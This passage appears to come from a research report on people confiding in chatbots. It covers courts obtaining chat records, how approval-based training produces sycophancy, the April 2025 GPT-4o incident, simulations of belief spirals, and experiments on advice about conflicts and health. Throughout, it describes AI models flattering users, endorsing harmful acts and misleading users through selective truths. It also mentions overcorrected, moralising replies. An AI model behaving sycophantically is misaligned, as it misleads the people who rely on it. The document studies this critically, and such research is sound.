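Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot records. The number is probably higher, since lawyers and police don't present everything they collect. One case involved a teenager, identified in filings as R.K.C., who had sued several social media companies over harm to his mental health. The defence put his private conversations with ChatGPT into the public record, including one in which he asked for help understanding something his father had said. A therapist's notes might have become public too, because people who sue over their mental health often give up some of the legal protection for their therapy records, but a boy his age is much less likely to think of a chat window as a medical record.

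Police often get chat records from the user's own phone, usually because the user agrees to a search. A promise of secrecy from the chatbot company would not prevent that.

Courts disagree about a narrower protection for material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. In February 2026 Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read conversations in which Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, had worked out his defence with Claude. He wrote that Heppner had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality". The same month a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a plaintiff suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to help draft her filings (NAAG, *AI Emerging Tech Brief*, 2026). The court reasoned that typing something into ChatGPT did not amount to showing it to an opponent, because ChatGPT is "a tool,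 not a person" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2026).

A Texas court has since sided with the Michigan ruling, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. In June a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records on similar grounds, as The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes. These decisions help people who use a chatbot to prepare a case, but not someone who has told it about an affair, a relapse or a wish to die, because none of that is legal work.

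In the most recent ruling, on 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the ChatGPT conversations of an 18-year-old who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The user had told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health. OpenAI wanted the records sealed and cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of people's electronic communications. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge found OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The case is unusual because the user is dead and the press had already published many of the conversations, but it shows that a company may be unable to keep a user's records secret even when it tries.

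## Theory: how training for approval can reinforce what a user already believes

People may confide in a chatbot because they don't expect it to judge them. The training that makes a chatbot accepting can also lead it to agree with users who are wrong. Researchers have modeled mathematically how this happens and how constant agreement could affect a person's beliefs.

### From ratings to agreement

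Training from feedback starts with a person reading two replies to the same message and picking the better one. Suppose a woman writes that her sister hasn't answered a text for two days and must be angry with her. In reply A, the chatbot agrees that the silence sounds like anger and tells her she has every right to be hurt. In reply B, it sympathises but points out that the silence could mean many things.

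The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives every reply a score. The usual formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B, and r(A) and r(B) are the replies' scores. exp(…) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

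The company then trains the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal result of this step:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is the conversation so far and y is a possible reply. The original model gives that reply with probability π₀(y | x), and the trained model gives it with probability π(y | x). The reply's score is r(x, y). β (beta) sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so the score has more effect when β is smaller. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

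Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters prefer the validating reply A 60% of the time. The first formula then gives a score gap of about 0.41. Suppose also that the original model gave each reply half the time, and that β is 0.1. The second formula multiplies the odds of the validating reply by exp(0.41 / 0.1), or roughly 58, so the trained model validates about 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would validate 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference.

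By the same arithmetic, if 60% of raters preferred reply B instead, the trained model would question the woman's conclusion 98% of the time. Training for approval therefore produces sycophancy only where raters favour agreement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

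Reward models favoured the correction on most questions, but a rater could look up the right answers to those questions. A rater comparing the two replies about the sister cannot find out whether she is angry, and so must judge mostly by how each reply feels.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message rates the replies, because someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer the reply that matches it. They have not tested this, but users do rate replies to their own messages when they press the thumbs-up button in a chat app. Training without a separate reward model would not remove the problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a chatbot directly on people's choices, but the method relies on the same relation between scores and behaviour, so a bias in the choices still reaches the chatbot.

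### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

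The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also contributed in some cases.

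OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem.

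OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when user trials go well. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. It would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training.

OpenAI's explanation fits the theory well, but it is an early assessment of several changes made at once and does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data. The company also conceded that personal advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work, although people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier.

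### How agreement can mislead a rational person

A sycophantic reply is dangerous when the user takes agreement as evidence. It is easy to dismiss if the user knows that the chatbot would have agreed with anything. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her sister has cut her off for good. She asks the chatbot about it on three evenings, and each time it agrees that her sister has. She assumes that the chatbot is four times as likely to agree if the belief is true as if it is false.

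By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, she should multiply her odds by four after each agreement. Her odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 9, 16 to 9 and then 64 to 9, which takes her confidence from 10% to 31%, 64% and about 88%. Her arithmetic is correct, but if she is wrong about the chatbot and it agrees whatever the truth is, its agreement is not evidence and her confidence should still be 10%.

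*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fuller version of this idea. The simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she states an opinion, picked at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then sees two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines, and reports one of them.

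An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and may make something up. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial, updates her belief by Bayes' rule and starts the next round.

The researchers started the user at 50% sure and gave each piece of evidence a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, so every report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. Twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones would leave her over 99% sure of the false claim, which the researchers counted as a catastrophic delusional spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy.

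A user who happens to hear a few misleading reports early on becomes more likely to voice the false opinion. A sycophantic chatbot then supports that opinion, which makes her more likely to voice it again. Such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they became significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, half of the users ended up convinced of the false claim, and the other half became just as convinced of the true one, with no better evidence for it. A chatbot that made up claims at random misled users less often than one that made up claims matching their opinions, so false information alone does not account for the effect.

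Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They restricted the chatbot to true statements, and they gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot behaves, but not of how often this one behaved sycophantically.

| Chatbot | User | When spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | Assumes it is impartial | At every level of sycophancy tested, from 10% of replies upwards |
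| Reports only true evidence | Assumes it is impartial | From 10% upwards, though spirals were rarer overall |
| May invent evidence | Knows it may be sycophantic | From 10% to 50% |
| Reports only true evidence | Knows it may be sycophantic | From 20% upwards |

Both remedies helped, but neither was enough. A chatbot can mislead someone by choosing which true statements to mention. It could keep telling the man with the bleeding that haemorrhoids are common, which is true, without telling him that he should see a doctor.

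The informed user goes wrong for a different reason. She has to work out from the same replies both what is true and how much the chatbot flatters her, and repeated agreement could mean either that it is flattering her or that she is right. If the chatbot invents supporting evidence most of the time, she soon notices and stops trusting it. Selective truths are harder to detect, and a sycophantic chatbot that told only truths was more dangerous for an informed user than one that invented evidence.

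#### What the simulation leaves out

Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner can be misled, it is unsurprising that real people are too. This is a good reply to anyone who blames users for being gullible. But their ideal reasoner has no source of information except the chatbot. The woman in the example can call her sister, and one call would outweigh many of the chatbot's replies. A later model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), includes more of a user's circumstances, including how much the person likes flattery and how genuine the sources are.

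The simulation also can't show how often delusional spirals happen to real people. At the highest level of sycophancy, half of the simulated users spiraled because they all started at 50% confidence, and spirals are rarer among users who start closer to the truth. To estimate the real rate, researchers would need to know how many people bring false beliefs to chatbots, how long they keep talking and whom else they ask. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is a reason to worry about small risks, but the 0.1% does not come from their model.

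Even the level of sycophancy is uncertain. As a rough guide, the researchers cite tests that found it in 50–70% of replies from leading models. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, add that the models in these tests changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. In the other sycophantic replies, agreeing with the user may have done less damage, or even moved the chatbot towards the right answer.

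#### A test with real people

Batista and Griffiths reached a similar conclusion in their own mathematical analysis. If a chatbot draws its examples from what the user already believes, each user grows more certain, but users as a group get no closer to the truth. They tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and had to work out its rule, which was that all the numbers were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and the chatbot gave them more sequences.

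When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied them in its usual manner, 5.9% did, similar to the 8.4% among people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Both chatbot groups became more confident. Someone who guesses "increases by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 learns very little but feels closer to the answer.

The comparison with random sequences was exploratory, and more people in that group dropped out, which may have distorted the result. Solving a puzzle for about five minutes is also very different from holding a belief about one's family or health. Still, the experiment supports the theory's central assumption that people treat a chatbot's agreeable examples as real evidence.

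### Warmth and accuracy

A chatbot can also become more agreeable without anyone rating its replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

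The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average than the original models', and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 when the user stated a mistaken belief, and 12.1 when a mistaken belief came with an expression of emotion. In one example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

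Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the damage. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a company that ran only those tests would miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

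These results matter for vulnerable users because sadness is common among people who seek comfort from a chatbot. The size of the effect in real products is less certain, because the models tested are older than those most people use now and companies may train for warmth more carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues say they may have overestimated the risk if people rarely combine personal disclosures, emotion and factual questions in one message. But a grieving man who asks whether his chest pain is serious may combine all three. The researchers say they may also have underestimated the risk, because companion apps may train on more intimate conversations than the study did.

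### Validation as support, and attempts to reduce sycophancy

Validation is also a normal part of helping someone. A person who admits to a relapse or a debt needs to feel able to keep talking, and will soon stop using a chatbot that corrects every sentence. In the example of the two sisters, reply B also validates the woman by acknowledging that the silence hurts, without confirming what she thinks it means.

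*Lost in Delusion* (2026) supports this distinction between feelings and beliefs. The study separated emotional validation from accepting the user's premises without challenge, and compared conversations involving delusions with others involving only distress. Accepting the premises was the only form of sycophancy whose link with safety differed between the two kinds of conversation. The researchers warn that each unchallenged delusional claim makes it harder to intervene later. Long runs of emotional validation were associated with moderately lower safety scores in both kinds of conversation, so comfort may be safer when the chatbot combines it with something else, such as a question or a practical suggestion.

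A chatbot can also be right to agree with a user who objects. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as giving a user's claim more weight than it deserves as evidence. By this standard, a chatbot should change its answer when a user supplies a reliable correction. Training it never to do so would make it worse at responding to people who know their own lives better than it does.

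Companies can try to reduce sycophancy during training. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering a reply's score when it agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from making the model more agreeable than it was at the start. They have proved that this is the smallest change that works in their idealised setting. However, it needs software that reliably detects agreement, which is hard to detect when a chatbot only implies it or conveys it by leaving something out. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they consider it an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

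Anthropic has reported some success in reducing sycophancy. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against its answers and 9% when they did not. The company then used the patterns that had led to sycophancy to create practice scenarios about relationships. Tested on real conversations that had already gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

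Another Claude model graded these conversations, and Anthropic cautions that it cannot attribute all of the improvement to the new training, because much else changed between the two versions. Correcting for sycophancy can also go too far. In testing the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found much less sycophancy but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Someone who has just confessed something shameful might find such a reply worse than flattery.

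Independent tests show that newer models have improved, but not steadily. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave models excerpts from the conversations of 18 people who had reported psychological harm, and used a model to grade the next reply. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was also less sycophantic than GPT-4o, at about 21% against 35.5%, but that was roughly the same level as the older GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers chose these excerpts because they contained harmful behaviour, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. Their automatic grader agreed with human judgements only about 78% of the time.

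By contrast, a broader study at Stanford found that language models' tendency to agree with users had grown worse, according to Губайловский's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* in the Russian magazine TechInsider. It was one of three weaknesses that grew worse, while almost half of those that researchers had described disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper about them.

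These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies may be measuring different behaviours. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* suggests that accepting a user's false claim, overpraising their work and taking their side in a personal matter may be separate problems, so reducing one might not reduce the others. A chatbot trained to stop accepting wrong arithmetic might still tell the woman that her sister is surely angry with her.

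## Experiments on advice: what people do with what they are told

A chatbot's opinion of a quarrel matters most if it changes what the user does next. The woman whose sister has gone quiet might read that her sister is surely angry but still ring her. In large experiments, several research teams gave people a language model's advice on conflicts, personal problems or medical symptoms and recorded what they then believed, decided or did.

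### Advice about conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots side with users. They gave 11,587 messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. Another model judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

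That figure is probably a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the researchers' chart labels each model with its difference from that rate. The average difference was 48, which would mean the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time. If 48% were a relative increase, they would have endorsed it about 58% of the time.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose posts where the vote had gone against the writer, and the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time. The technology site The Decoder describes a mild case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the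 person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The remaining messages described harmful acts, such as lying about when documents were sent or pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models' endorsement rate for these was 47%. But this rate, like the one for general advice, counts only replies that took a clear position, and the typical model took one on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. About one reply in ten therefore approved of the act outright, although a reply can help someone do a harmful thing without praising it.

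#### What one conversation changed

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. Voters had found the writer in the wrong in all four, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to approve or to disapprove of what the person had done.

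Participants then rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the average effect of approval, compared with disapproval, on these 1-to-7 ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
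| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. The closest measure of behaviour was the letters participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

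Participants preferred the approving replies, even though these made them less willing to apologise. They rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. A company that judged advice by user satisfaction would therefore have chosen the approving replies.

A warm tone made no significant difference to how people judged the conflict. Participants trusted a reply labelled as AI-written less than one labelled as human-written, but both influenced them equally, so such a label is unlikely to protect people from flattery. The replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the approving chatbot as "fair" or "honest". It may have influenced them partly because its replies included less about the other person's point of view.

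#### How far the findings go

The experiments compared approval with disapproval. They had no neutral group because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table could therefore come partly from the disapproving chatbot, which may have made people doubt themselves more than they would have alone.

This matters especially for real conflicts, because nobody in the experiment knew who had been at fault. Being less willing to apologise is bad for someone who has treated a friend badly, but it may be good for a woman whose partner controls her money and has taught her that every argument is her fault. A chatbot could harm her more by reflexively disagreeing with her than by reflexively agreeing.

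In July 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, printed a letter about it by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the comparison with humans. Meng argued that popular online comments may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where they flatter too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

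In a reply also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers said that no single human baseline is right, because people treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be impartial. Judgements from paid online workers had led to the same conclusion. It is still unknown whether close friends would agree with a user more or less often than strangers do. The dispute mainly affects the 49% figure, because the experiments compared two kinds of reply with each other.

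*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides stronger evidence that flattering advice does not always entrench people. It gave 1,500 participants sycophantic AI advice across 30 decision settings, and people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people found useful information in the advice and, on average, discounted the flattery, although more flattering replies still moved them further. Advice may be more likely to have this effect when a decision involves relevant facts to learn than in a family quarrel where the chatbot has heard only one side.

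One conversation also can't show what months of agreeable advice do to someone. Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford University, 2026). *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people. One experiment assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, and followed them over time. The effect in the paper's title is a change in how people feel about others, which may or may not lead them to see others less.

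### Whether people follow the advice

An intention to apologise, or not to, can fade by the next morning. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people two to three weeks after a conversation with GPT-4o what they had done. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults in July 2025 who broadly matched the British census. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions for the 20-minute conversation.

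Eight of the conditions covered every combination of three choices: whether to instruct GPT-4o to emphasise safety, whether to instruct it to give specific and practical advice, and whether to give it the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth condition, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest.

In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% of people later reported following the advice. GPT-4o also gave suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group reported following them. Some of the 75.6% may therefore reflect a general readiness to try things, or to report having tried them. Even so, the difference between the groups suggests that people took advice about their own problems seriously.

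People were not much more cautious when more depended on the advice. Luettgau and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each conversation's main suggestion was. More than 60% of people followed suggestions with high or very high stakes, and the researchers did not detect a decline as stakes rose. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity. Most participants brought fairly ordinary problems, so these results are based on fewer people. The figures also don't show how many people asked a friend or a doctor before acting.

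Access to personal details raised the share of people who followed GPT-4o's advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and was the only one of the three settings that made a reliable difference. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow the advice. The model's overall level of sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice, though an exploratory analysis linked flattery to higher rates of following it.

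A chatbot that remembers its users could gain more influence than GPT-4o did in 20 minutes. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot either kept no information, remembered earlier sessions or had a summary of a long personal survey. Changes in how competent, useful and close it seemed came mainly from repeated use, and less from personalisation. Talking to it could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other humans for advice. Every participant used a chatbot, so the changes over time can't be compared with those in a group that used none.

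People don't accept everything a chatbot suggests. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. This selectiveness offers some protection against absurd advice, but much less against wrong advice that sounds sensible.

#### Effects on well-being

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who did not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better for reasons other than the advice.

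The researchers also checked for harm to a minority that the averages would not show. In each condition, roughly 6–8% of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. The rate was similar among those who had only chatted about hobbies, so there was no sign that advice had caused the worsening.

Both groups talked to GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show whether talking to it is better than no conversation. The conversations also weren't meant to treat an illness, unlike those in trials that test whether chatbots relieve symptoms. And advice can be useful without improving someone's mood. If the man with the bleeding follows a suggestion to see his doctor, he may be more anxious for the next fortnight, even though the suggestion was good.

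#### Harmful replies and the filter

Luettgau and colleagues screened every GPT-4o reply before participants saw it, using a smaller model they had trained on examples that clinicians, careers coaches and relationship counsellors had rated for harm. If this filter flagged a reply, GPT-4o had to write another. The researchers later read the flagged replies and found that some contained potentially harmful advice. These made up 0.09% of all the replies GPT-4o had produced. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have received at least one of them.

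Instructions to emphasise safety made no measurable difference to these rates. Harmful replies were so rare that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that a careful prompt can replace a filter.

The true rate may be higher than 0.09%, because the researchers looked for harmful replies only among those the filter had flagged and would not have counted any it missed. In tests, the filter separated safe from harmful replies with 96% accuracy. But that figure describes fairly clear cases, because the experts who rated the training examples often disagreed about what was harmful, and the researchers removed the most disputed examples.

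### How a small risk adds up

A risk of 0.09% per reply sounds negligible, but people who confide in a chatbot may receive hundreds of replies. If every reply carried the same risk p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one potentially harmful reply among n would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.0009 and n is 200, the chance is 1 − 0.9991²⁰⁰, or about 16%. Someone who gets ten replies a night reaches 200 in 20 days. After 1,000 replies, the chance would be about 59%.

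The calculation shows how a low rate can become a considerable risk, but its assumption of independence is doubtful because harmful replies probably cluster around certain people and subjects. Suppose that nine users in ten only ask about things that GPT-4o handles safely, and that the tenth faces a risk of 0.9% per reply. The average is still 0.09%. After 200 replies, about 84% of the people in the risky group would have received a potentially harmful reply, and nobody else would have. The share among all users would be about 8%, half the earlier figure, but the users who most need good advice would face a much higher risk than the average.

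Replies within one conversation also depend on each other. A model's earlier messages are part of the input for its next one, so a mistaken assumption can carry over. Luettgau's team measured the 0.09% in 20-minute conversations, and Anthropic's tests found that Claude models did worse over many messages than on single ones. On the other hand, a reply an expert would call potentially harmful does no damage if the user ignores it or knows better.

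### Judging medical symptoms

Advice can also fail when the chatbot has the right knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten invented medical cases. Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath.

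The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants had to decide what kind of care they would need if the case were their own, and name the conditions they had in mind.

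Given the full text of a case, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did significantly better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

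#### Where the exchange broke down

The first problem was that users left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which gave the model little room to suggest another cause. The man with the bleeding might likewise ask only whether haemorrhoids can bleed for three weeks.

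Given incomplete information, the models named a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model. They also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Users then missed much of the remaining good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Users had to choose among them, and 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct, barely better than the models' unsorted suggestions. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others steered the conversation away from a mistake, so users without medical training can sometimes avoid one.

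#### What the result means for users and testers

Rebecca Payne, a family doctor who worked on the study, warns in the Oxford researchers' press release that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The advice to lie down, given to the person with the brain haemorrhage, is an example. On average, though, chatbot users chose the right kind of care about as often as the control group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these chatbots failed to help than that they led people to worse decisions.

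The study by Bean and colleagues is also evidence against judging a medical chatbot by its exam results. On questions from American medical licensing exams, the models sometimes scored above 80% on a subject where their users scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the human participants with simulated users played by GPT-4o. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and their results did not show which cases real people would find hard.

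The participants were not ill, and they had a written description of the symptoms. A real patient has to notice the symptoms first, and may be too frightened or embarrassed to mention all of them. But real patients have more reason to concentrate than someone paid £2.25 to take part in a study. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and current models are much more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge alone would not have revealed the symptoms that people left out, although a model that asked better questions could have brought them out.

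### Advice without supervision

Participants in these experiments had more protection than most people who ask a chatbot for advice at home. Luettgau and colleagues filtered the replies, gave participants information about mental health support and checked on them weeks later. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their chatbot sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions before the main study. Bean's team could compare each decision with seven doctors' answers. Some companies also run filters, but ordinary users don't have a researcher following their conversations.

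A doctor hearing about three weeks of bleeding would ask about weight loss, changes in bowel habit and relatives with cancer, because patients often don't know which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of how much a patient's history contributes to diagnosis. For 66 of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the one they finally accepted. The paper proposes testing whether a chatbot asks the key questions first, corrects an unsafe plan and leaves a summary that a clinician can use. A chatbot can learn to do these things, but if it skips a question, there may be nobody else in the conversation to ask it.

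Chatbots also rarely follow up on their advice. A doctor who thinks a headache is probably harmless may arrange to see the patient again, and a friend who advised someone to leave a job will probably ask how it went. A chatbot's advice may be just as sensible, but the user usually has to remember it, notice that things are getting worse and reopen the conversation. That is a lot to expect of someone who is very depressed or confused. The three main experiments recruited from the general adult public, not people in crisis, and mostly tested older models, so they can't show how often someone in that state would do all this.

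A bad outcome may also not be visible in the conversation. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a row with his brother, reads that he did nothing wrong and decides not to apologise. The brothers don't speak for two years. The man found the chatbot fair and helpful, so he has no reason to blame it, and he may well have given its answer a positive rating.

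## Tests of chatbots' answers to people in distress

Chatbots seem safe partly because their replies sound kind. In blind comparisons, people rate chatbots' supportive messages as highly as ones written by ordinary people, and sometimes more highly.

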